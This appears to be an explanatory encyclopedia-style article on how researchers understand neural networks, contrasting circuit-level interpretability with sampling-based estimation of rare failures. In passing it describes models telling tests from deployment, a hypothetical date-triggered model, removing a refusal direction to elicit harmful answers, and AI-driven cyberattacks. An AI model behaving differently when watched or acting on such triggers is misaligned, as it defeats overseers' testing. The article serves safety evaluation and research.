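# Mechanistic explanation and statistical estimation of neural networks: what counts as understanding a model

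## The question, and why running the model is not enough

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a large collection of numbers rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Such networks now answer questions, write software and recognise images. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by over 100 independent experts, put the number of people who use general-purpose AI in daily life at almost a billion and described the models' inner workings as "poorly understood". Researchers can improve on that in two broad ways: by working out how a network's parts produce its behaviour (mechanistic explanation), or by running it many times and measuring what it does (statistical estimation). They disagree about which of these amounts to understanding, and about how much assurance either can give for inputs that nobody has tried.

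### What a trained network is

The basic element, a neuron, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives 3 and 4 passes on 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. If it receives 1 and 4 instead, the sum is −2 and it passes on 0. The number that comes out on a given input is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study the plainest network of this kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP). With two hidden layers it is the function

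M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)),

where x is the list of input numbers and each W is a table, or matrix, that holds the weights of one layer. Language models have a more elaborate layout, the transformer, with a mechanism called attention that picks out the relevant parts of the input, but they too are layers of weights and activations.

Developers choose a large network's layout and a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. A training algorithm then sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples and adjusting all the weights slightly to lower the average loss. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* (2025) points out that developers only have to design this process, and that they almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

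Anyone who has a network's file can read every weight to the last decimal place. In a 2026 contest that the platform AIcrowd runs with the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation prominent in this dispute, each network has eight layers of 256 neurons, and contestants receive all 8 × 256² = 524,288 of its weights. It is much harder to work out from the weights why they work. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives an example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). One can easily measure how often the language model GPT-5.6 solves maths problems generated from a simple distribution. No one can yet predict that rate by analysing how the model works, and Christiano calls the model "a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic".

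In 2026, language models began to interpret the weights of small networks, so it is no longer always true that a network's weights can be read but the reasons for its outputs cannot. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute had two language models translate a network that plays the video game Breakout into ordinary code. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. But one of the two models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had earlier written that network's weights according to a plan. When the researchers gave Astra networks trained in the usual way on three games they had invented, it recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed how the game works.

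Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found a similar gap with Claude Opus 5.5 and small image classifiers. Claude correctly noticed that the output weights fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed reordered the labels, Claude found the two groups in their new places but misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it was reciting the familiar order of a public dataset. Sometimes the weights alone were not enough. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which Astra failed, in all four attempts, to tell from the weights which of two small language models was sycophantic (inclined to flatter its user). Astra succeeded once it could see the models' attention patterns on its own prompts.

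The largest of these tests, *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026), set Astra 1,461 problems about small networks. Astra solved all 448 in which the weights alone fix the answer. Of its 243 failures, 228 were on problems where the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data, such as photographs, that Astra had not seen. This is hardly a permanent limit, since its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 14 of 15 especially hard photograph problems, of which Astra had solved one. But most of the failures fell there because a network's behaviour depends on its inputs as well as its weights, so a question about behaviour has to specify both.

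### Behaviour as an expected value

The standard way to specify them is to name an input distribution D, meaning a stated probability distribution from which the inputs come, and a function f that scores the output. The question is then the size of

μ = E[f(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

which is the average score over all inputs, each weighted by its probability. If f is 1 when the output is a failure and 0 otherwise, μ is the failure rate. With other choices of f it is the average loss, or the mean activation of a single neuron. For a toy problem D may be a bell curve or a string of random bits. For a chatbot it is whatever people will type, which no one can write down, and testers make do with a collection of examples.

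Sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, answers the question with no insight into the network whatever. Draw N inputs independently from D, run the network on each, and average the N scores. Some samples come out too high and others too low, but the estimate is right on average, so its mean squared error (the average of the squared difference from μ) equals its variance. If a single score has variance σ², the sum of N independent scores has variance Nσ². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which leaves

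mean squared error = Nσ²/N² = σ²/N.

This formula does not include the number of weights or the number of inputs. Each run of a bigger network takes more compute, but no more runs are needed if σ² stays the same, which is a large part of why sampling is so hard to beat. Wu and colleagues use sampling as their baseline, with N = 1/ε² runs for a squared error of order ε².

But the typical error, the square root of σ²/N, shrinks slowly as N grows. For a network that fails on 1% of inputs, σ² is 0.01 × 0.99, and 10,000 runs estimate the failure rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. Estimating it to within about a hundredth of a percentage point takes a million runs.

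### What a million clean runs allow

Suppose a tester makes a million runs and sees no failures. The sample average is zero, but the true failure rate p may not be. The chance of N runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N, and the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%. The borderline case is (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, the borderline rate is p ≈ 3/N. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

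So a million clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 in a million. Over a billion uses, roughly one for each person in the safety report's count, that is up to 3,000 expected failures. To lower that limit to one, the tester would need three billion clean runs.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the later uses and that the network behaves the same way on both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. When a model does this, a clean test record is much weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

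Mean squared error is also a poor guide when failures are this rare. If the failure probability p is 10⁻⁶, guessing zero without running the model gives a squared error of p², or 10⁻¹². Estimating p from N = 1,000 sampled runs gives a mean squared error of about p/N = 10⁻⁹, which is a thousand times larger. Sampling has the lower error only when N exceeds 1/p. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* gives the example of a combination lock, for which "it basically never opens" is a very accurate estimate in absolute terms but contains no information about the lock. Estimates of rare failures should therefore be judged by their error relative to p, and reducing that error to 10% takes about 100/p runs, or a hundred million in this case.

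### Average, rare and worst

People often confuse three questions that a simple example can separate. Suppose a network reads 100 bits and behaves perfectly on every string except one.

Its average performance over random strings is excellent. Sampling will show this in an afternoon, which is enough for many purposes. The probability of the rare failure is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. This is also an expected value, with the same formula as before, but a billion runs would almost certainly return zero, as they would for a network with no flaw. In a 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton, who leads research at ARC, defined the problem as one where the tester can do perhaps a billion runs and the probability is less than one in a billion. The worst-case question is whether any string at all makes the network fail, and the answer is yes. This question concerns the maximum of f over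 a stated set of inputs, not a probability, and the maximum can occur at a single point that carries no weight in any average. One of the problems that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani set was to find the largest output of a six-layer ReLU network when each of its twelve inputs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and to give a point that attains it.

A good answer to one of these questions does little to answer the others. An average can be fine while the worst case is terrible, and a terrible worst case may never turn up in practice. The questions are connected because the distribution of inputs can change. If someone learns the fatal string and types it in, the failure rate on that person's inputs is 100%. Hilton gives the example of a model that works normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. Such a model would almost never fail on today's documents but would fail routinely in 2032.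 Hilton cares about tiny probabilities mainly as a way to study behaviour that a shift in the inputs could make common.

### Inferring from cases and inferring from structure

Sampling is a form of inductive inference, which generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones. When the draws are random, this is sound within the margins worked out above, but it neither requires nor provides a reason why the unobserved cases should resemble the observed ones. Deductive inference starts from the network's structure and derives what must follow, or what one should expect.

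*Competing with sampling*, by Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, shows how far a sampling estimate and a deductive one can differ. Suppose a network reads n bits, and a crude analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. It is then run on a hundred inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling now puts the average at 1. A strictly deductive estimator puts it at 100/2ⁿ, because it counts 1 for each tested input and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest, having found nothing in the structure that connects them to the tested ones. If the network always outputs 1, the deductive estimate is far too low, and it stays that way until someone explains why the output is always 1. Neyman is betting that a short explanation exists in such cases.

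In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Neyman's colleague Michael Winer extends the ban on induction to the network's parts. If two neurons' activations are correlated on a hundred samples, one may not assume that they are correlated in general. One may still run the network and choose at random which inputs to examine. The only restriction is that one may not assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones.

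But deduction can answer questions that a limited run cannot. In another of Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's problems, a network of about 20 neurons feeds its activations back into itself at every step and contains six counters. The task is to find after exactly how many steps each output repeats. The answer can exceed 10¹³, but a permitted run shows only 1,024 steps, during which the output may not repeat at all. Astra worked out each counter's period from the weights and combined the periods by modular arithmetic, much as one can work out that a 7-day cycle and an 11-day cycle coincide every 77 days. It solved all 20 instances without running the network. However, these networks had tidy mechanisms, with weights written by a program. The main dispute is whether anything comparable is possible for trained networks.

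The parties to that dispute have different standards for understanding a model. Those who study circuits want a description of which parts of the network carry out which computations. Others rely on measured behaviour, and judge their understanding by how well a model's test results predict what it does next. Researchers from formal verification want a proof, derived from the weights in checkable steps, that bounds how badly the network can perform. ARC looks for heuristic arguments, which deduce a best estimate from the network's structure and remain open to correction. It conjectures that, with a suitable explanation, these estimates can be as accurate as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle.

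## Understanding as a description of the circuits inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability think that training builds an algorithm into a network's weights, and that understanding the network means recovering that algorithm in terms a person can follow. The recovered algorithm must also correctly predict how the output changes when someone changes an intermediate quantity inside the network. Researchers usually describe the algorithm in terms of circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that, with its connections, carries out an identifiable computation.

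Describing a model's circuits is difficult, but it would explain why the model's answers are correct, which sampling does not. Someone who knows the mechanism can expect the next answer to be correct because the same steps will run on the next input, and may also see which inputs make those steps go wrong.

### Addition on a circle

The standard example of a complete account is of a small transformer that does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means starting again from 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. The network has one attention layer and one layer of 512 neurons, and it gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. It was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered nearly all the others correctly, so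 it had not just memorised its examples.

The network learned to use trigonometry. For a whole number k, called the frequency, each number a sits on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Increasing a by 113 adds k full turns and returns to the same point, so adding two numbers with wrap-around at 113 becomes adding two angles. The network does this in four steps.

1. The embedding, a table that converts each input number into activations, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
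2. The attention layer and the neurons multiply these values and combine the products:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each candidate answer c, the output weights compute
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
 This takes only a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the weights already contain.
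4. The network does the same at several frequencies and adds up the results.

When c is the right answer, a+b−c is a multiple of 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and its cosine is 1, the maximum. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. For 100 + 50 at frequency 14, the right answer, 37, scores 1, but 45 scores 0.998, because 45 is eight more than 37 and eight steps at this frequency make 112/113 of a full turn. The trained network relies on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If their cosines were added with equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 45 only about 1.4.

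Nanda and colleagues found this algorithm by looking for periodic patterns in the weights and activations. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, make up almost all of the matrix that maps neurons to logits. The remainder is under 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along these directions, the sines and cosines of w(a+b) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations.

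They then deleted everything in the logits except the five frequencies, and the loss fell by 70%, so the discarded part had been slightly hurting performance. Deleting any one of the five made the loss much worse. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.27, which is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers the same probability (ln 113, or about 4.73).

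Knowing the circuit also let the researchers see progress that the network's behaviour did not show. For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs. Over the next 8,000, the loss stayed flat on both training pairs and unseen pairs. But when the researchers measured the loss on training pairs with the five frequencies removed, it rose steadily over the same period, which meant that the network was coming to depend on the circuit. Performance on unseen pairs jumped only later, while training was clearing away the memorised answers. This may be the best argument for circuits in this case, although Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when such a jump would come.

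Even for this network, the account is approximate. The five frequencies explain 95% of the variance in the logits, and 79 of the 512 neurons do not closely fit a single frequency. Running the network on all 12,769 input pairs also measures its accuracy exactly, without any knowledge of the circuit. Language models have far too many possible inputs to test them all, and they are also far harder to analyze by hand.

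### From neurons to features

Early attempts to understand language models by finding what each neuron responds to went badly because many neurons responded to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over several of them. Researchers therefore began training a second network to re-express the first network's activations as features, which are properties of the input that the first network represents internally.

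Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They replaced its MLP neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which has 30 million features and is trained to reproduce the neurons' output with only a few features active at a time. To label a feature, someone reads the texts on which it is active and identifies what they have in common.

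The substitute is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference from the original model. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed, which makes the effect of one feature on a later one easy to calculate. If feature s has activation a and its connection to feature t has total strength w, then s contributes a × w to the input of t. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature and error term and an edge for each contribution. Researchers then prune the weak edges and group features with related meanings. *Circuit Tracing*, in the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the method.

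One prompt asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model might have memorised "Austin", or it might first have identified the state as Texas. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas. To check the longer route in Claude itself, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features. The Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead replaced the Texas features with the California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

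The model also planned a rhyme, which would have been hard to establish from its behavior alone. Asked to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended naturally in "habit". They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined.

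Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that even the successes capture a small fraction of the mechanism. They call their published examples a biased sample. Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have since worked together to replicate and extend the work.

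The quarter is a share of prompts, unlike μ, which is an average over an input distribution. An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, so it does not show how often the model names the right capital, or even whether the model uses the same mechanism on the next question about a city. Lindsey and colleagues look for features and connections that recur across prompts, which gives a lower bound on how far a mechanism generalises. They write that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was not dangerous.

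### Neurons again

In late 2026 several researchers argued that the turn to learned features had been largely unnecessary. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, withdraws an interpretation that Cammarata had helped establish. The best-known circuit offered as evidence of superposition came from an image model in which a car feature seemed to be stored across unrelated dog neurons. A re-examination found nothing later in the network that read the car feature back out of those neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now attributes most of the mess in that model to its architecture and to weak tools. When the architecture gets ordinary improvements but the size and training data stay the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret.

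The change is just as large for language models. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says the exact shares depend on what counts as a single job, but no threshold seems likely to explain a gap this large.

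Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show that a neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still have one clear effect on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about a password cracker and on text about the Gospels. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. Judged by what they add to the output, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe neurons by the small circuits they take part in and test the descriptions by using them to predict when the neurons will fire.

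If these results hold up across models, researchers can study the original network directly, without a substitute network or error terms. They would still have to work out how the parts combine. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe the ambitious version of the goal as reading a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. One obstacle is that thousands of components communicate through a much narrower shared channel, so some have strong connections that don't help the computation or even harm it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone reading these weights as a program would therefore find instructions that never run. Turner and colleagues are now studying such connections in a one-layer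 transformer, where they can measure each one's effect on the output and whether it helps.

### How to test a circuit claim

Plausible explanations of a circuit are easy to invent, so researchers test them by changing the network. In the simplest test, ablation, they remove a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input, and measure how much worse the network performs. They can also remove everything except the proposed circuit to calculate a faithfulness score, the share of the full network's performance that the circuit keeps.

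In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On average, the full model scored the right name (here, "Mary") 3.56 higher than the wrong one. When they replaced all activations outside a circuit of 26 attention heads with average values, the gap was within 0.46 of the full model's, giving the circuit a faithfulness of 87%.

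Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the network on two prompts, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves:

share restored = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted).

Here "clean" is the output on the first prompt and "corrupted" is the output on the second. Suppose the model's preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento" is 4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt. If copying one activation from the Dallas run into the Oakland run raises the preference to 2, the patch restores (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%, of the difference.

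Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes 129 two-option multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement of harmful intent to each question lowered accuracy to 48.1%. The team traced this drop to a refusal feature that kept attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the loss. This shows that the feature has a large effect, but not that it is the whole mechanism.

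Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing*, tests what a hypothesis claims to be irrelevant. In the addition network, one might claim that the neurons' activations matter only through the sum a + b modulo 113. Then it should be harmless to replace the activations for 3 + 4 with those for 60 + 60, since both sums come to 7. The researcher makes every swap of this kind that the hypothesis permits and computes

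loss recovered = (chance loss − scrubbed loss)/(chance loss − original loss).

A perfect hypothesis recovers 100%, but so does the trivial hypothesis that everything matters, because it permits no swaps. A high percentage is impressive only if a lot of detail is irrelevant under the hypothesis.

Causal abstraction requires the proposed algorithm to be specified in full. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) write the algorithm as a causal model with named variables and match each variable to some of the network's activations. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S, the sum of the first two. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3. If the researcher replaces it with 9, the value of S on (4, 5, 6), the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then replaces the network activations matched to S with those from (4,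 5, 6) and checks whether the network also outputs 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

For attribution graphs, two common scores measure how much of the influence on the output passes through the explained features. *Replacement* counts only influence that passes through explained features all the way from prompt to output, while *completeness* also gives partial credit for paths that are only partly explained. On two circuits about capital cities, the simplified graphs in *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. So by the stricter score, almost half of the influence passed through something the explanation left out, even in this favourite example.

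Interventions can also make a graph seem more accurate than it is. Lindsey and colleagues point out that their method fixes activations up to a chosen layer, so some of the predicted effects before that layer must appear regardless of how the model works. They put most weight on changes in the model's final output, which cannot arise this way. They also warn that a chain of steps in the graph may not exist in the model. Conversely, a cross-layer transcoder may represent a chain of steps in the model as several direct connections, and so give the right answers through a different mechanism. The pressure to keep few features active can encourage this.

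### Unstable scores and rival circuits

The choice of ablation can change how important a component seems. If a neuron's activation is 10 on every input, setting it to zero may wreck the network and make the neuron seem vital, while setting it to its average changes nothing and makes it seem useless. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reports similar sensitivity in published circuits, including the one for Mary and John. Faithfulness scores depended heavily on whether the experimenter removed whole components or only the connections between them, and on what replaced them.

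They concluded that the ablation method partly determines which task the circuit has to perform. Replacing components' activations with their averages over similar sentences still gives the network whatever those sentences have in common, so the circuit has to account only for the differences. Setting the activations to zero removes that shared information, so the circuit has to account for it too. Both methods are legitimate, but researchers should state which one they used. The 87% figure is meaningful only for the procedure that produced it, and it cannot serve as a general measure of how much of a behaviour someone understands. It is also an average over prompts, and a circuit with a good average can do very badly on its worst inputs.

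In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the usual criteria, using networks small enough to check every candidate. One was a small MLP trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They searched its possible sub-networks and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each of these could be interpreted as a set of logic gates in more than 500 consistent ways, on average. When they instead started from candidate algorithms, several matched the network's activations under causal tests, and a single algorithm could match them in different places.

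Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, a network of any size can be matched to any algorithm if the map between the two can be arbitrarily complicated. With such maps, even language models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task, which they cannot perform. Most researchers allow only simple maps, such as directions in the activations, but then a causal test supports an explanation only together with an assumption about how networks store information.

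Méloux and colleagues suggest another reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it. This is convincing for XOR, because there are only four inputs and all 85 circuits agree on every one. It is less convincing for a language model, because two explanations may agree on every prompt anyone has tried but disagree on new ones, where explanations were supposed to be most useful.

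Modular addition has its own version of the problem. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts, Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm that Nanda found the "clock", and showed that other networks learn a different one, the "pizza". A pizza network first adds the positions of a and b on the circle:

cos(wa) + cos(wb) = 2cos(w(a−b)/2)cos(w(a+b)/2).

The sine works the same way, so the result points along the angle w(a+b)/2, half the angle that the clock uses. But its length depends on a − b. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, hardly any signal remains at that frequency, which helps distinguish the two algorithms. A network can also run several algorithms in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm that covers the different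 solutions. Whether these networks share a mechanism thus depends partly on how detailed the description is.

There may not always be an algorithm to find. Lindsey and colleagues describe two findings about arithmetic in language models. Nikankin and colleagues found a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each recognise some pattern in the numbers and promote matching answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the clock algorithm, with the numbers on a helix instead of a circle. Both can be true of the same model, much as the Dallas prompt triggered both a chain of steps and a shortcut. A full account would then be a long list of partial mechanisms with their relative weights, which is still an explanation but one that a person could hardly hold in mind.

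### What the field now aims for

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already announced such a shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

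One of Lindsey's reasons is that people may soon catch fewer problems by reading what a model writes, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways, including cyberattacks on real people and systems, and someone has to find out why. Investigators need to know what drove one particular decision, and they can learn that while most of the network remains unexplained.

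Some newer tools explain activations without identifying circuits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without stating this in its output. The descriptions are easy to read, but training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward the descriptions for being true. The researchers therefore checked their findings with independent methods.

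## Understanding as measured and forecast behaviour

Researchers who study circuits settle their disputes by deleting a component or swapping an activation, then measuring the network's output. On the statistical view, measuring behaviour is enough, because a model helps or harms people only through what it does. Random samples give an unbiased estimate of how often it does each, with a margin of error the tester can calculate, however the network works internally. Life insurers similarly predict how many customers will die next year without knowing what will kill each one. An account of the internals can convince people and still be wrong, as when researchers thought an image model stored a car feature among its dog neurons.

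Rare behaviour is hard to measure, since even a million runs without a failure are consistent with a rate of three failures per million uses. Testers can estimate lower rates by making the rare event more common in their tests and correcting the estimate for that change, or by fitting a curve to the riskiest cases they have seen and extrapolating from it.

### One prompt, ten thousand answers

A language model writes an answer one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with no special wording to get round the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6%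 of the requests harmfully when it always took the most likely token. When tokens were drawn at random and the model answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and at this scale even rare mistakes matter. If every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would still find a "harmful" answer to 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure implies that the judge did better than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But the sampling margin of error does not cover the judge's mistakes, which could easily outnumber the real cases when the behaviour is very rare.

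### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and it will usually miss behaviour that occurs once in a million answers. Importance sampling draws from a different model, the proposal, which misbehaves more often, and then gives each draw a weight to correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. After N draws from the proposal, the estimate of the harmful rate μ is

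(1/N) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

If the proposal gives a harmful answer 500 times as often as the original does, each appearance counts for 1/500. To see why this is unbiased, average one term over everything the proposal might draw:

Σₓ q(x) · h(x) p(x)/q(x) = Σₓ p(x) h(x) = μ.

The q cancels. The only condition is that the proposal must have some chance of giving every harmful answer that the original can give.

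Suppose a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time. It gives a blunt harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and a harmful answer with a disclaimer with probability 0.0009, so μ is 0.001. Here are two proposals that both give harmful answers half the time:

| Answer | Original p | Balanced q | Weight p/q | Lopsided q | Weight p/q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal (counts as 0) | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 0.5 | 1.998 |
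| Harmful, blunt | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.499999 | 0.0002 |
| Harmful, with disclaimer | 0.0009 | 0.45 | 0.002 | 0.000001 | 900 |

With the balanced proposal, about 500 of 1,000 draws are harmful and each of these counts for 0.002, so the estimate is close to 500 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.001. Its typical error is about 3% of μ, compared with about 100% for 1,000 plain draws from the original model.

The lopsided proposal favours blunt answers and almost never produces disclaimers. Its estimate is still unbiased, because 0.499999 × 0.0002 + 0.000001 × 900 = 0.001. But in about 999 experiments out of 1,000, a run of 1,000 draws contains no disclaimer, and the estimate is near 0.0001, a tenth of the true value. In about one experiment in 1,000, a single draw with a weight of 900 raises the estimate to 0.9. The variance is about 800 times that of plain sampling, yet someone who repeated the experiment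 a few times would get almost the same estimate each time.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts:

variance = (μ²/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the proposal's chance of a harmful answer, which is one half for both proposals in the table. χ² measures how far the proposal distorts the proportions among the harmful answers, and is 0 for the balanced proposal and about 405,000 for the lopsided one. A tester who has only the drawn answers cannot reliably estimate χ², because the proposal rarely gives the answers that contribute most to it. Yang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, weights can look normal while whole families of harmful answers are missing.

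Extreme weights are hard to avoid with long answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the original model's probability is 1.05 times the proposal's on each of 200 tokens, the answer's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

### Making rare answers common

Angell and colleagues built their proposals by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They took the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests as the direction that drives refusal, and partly removed it. To limit extreme importance weights, they could blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first part of the answer. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

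The resulting estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer draws, and 500 draws were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. At that level, 10,000 plain samples contain one harmful answer on average, so the reference estimate is rough as well. The method uses a finding about the model's internals, the refusal direction, but a poor direction only makes the estimate noisier and does not bias it.

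Importance sampling can become very noisy. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, ran it on Llama-3.1-8B with a budget of 1,024 samples. Averaged over five repeats, its estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% on three categories of harm. By the σ²/N formula, a single plain run of 1,024 samples would typically have been off by about 19%, 16% and 62%. In the first two categories, the steered model gave harmful answers less often than the original, although steering was meant to make them more frequent. Harmful answers were also fairly common in all three categories, at between 0.25% and 4%, so importance sampling had less room to improve on plain sampling.

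Liu and colleagues use no proposal distribution. They let the original model write many answers in parallel and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by their internal activations. They then drop some answers from crowded groups and copy answers in sparse ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups. For a toxic continuation of a children's story, with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the best versions of the method needed about half as many samples as plain sampling. The saving is modest, but the samples remain usable if someone later widens the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened it, estimates from reused steered samples were up to 58% too low, while most versions of their own method stayed within a few per cent.

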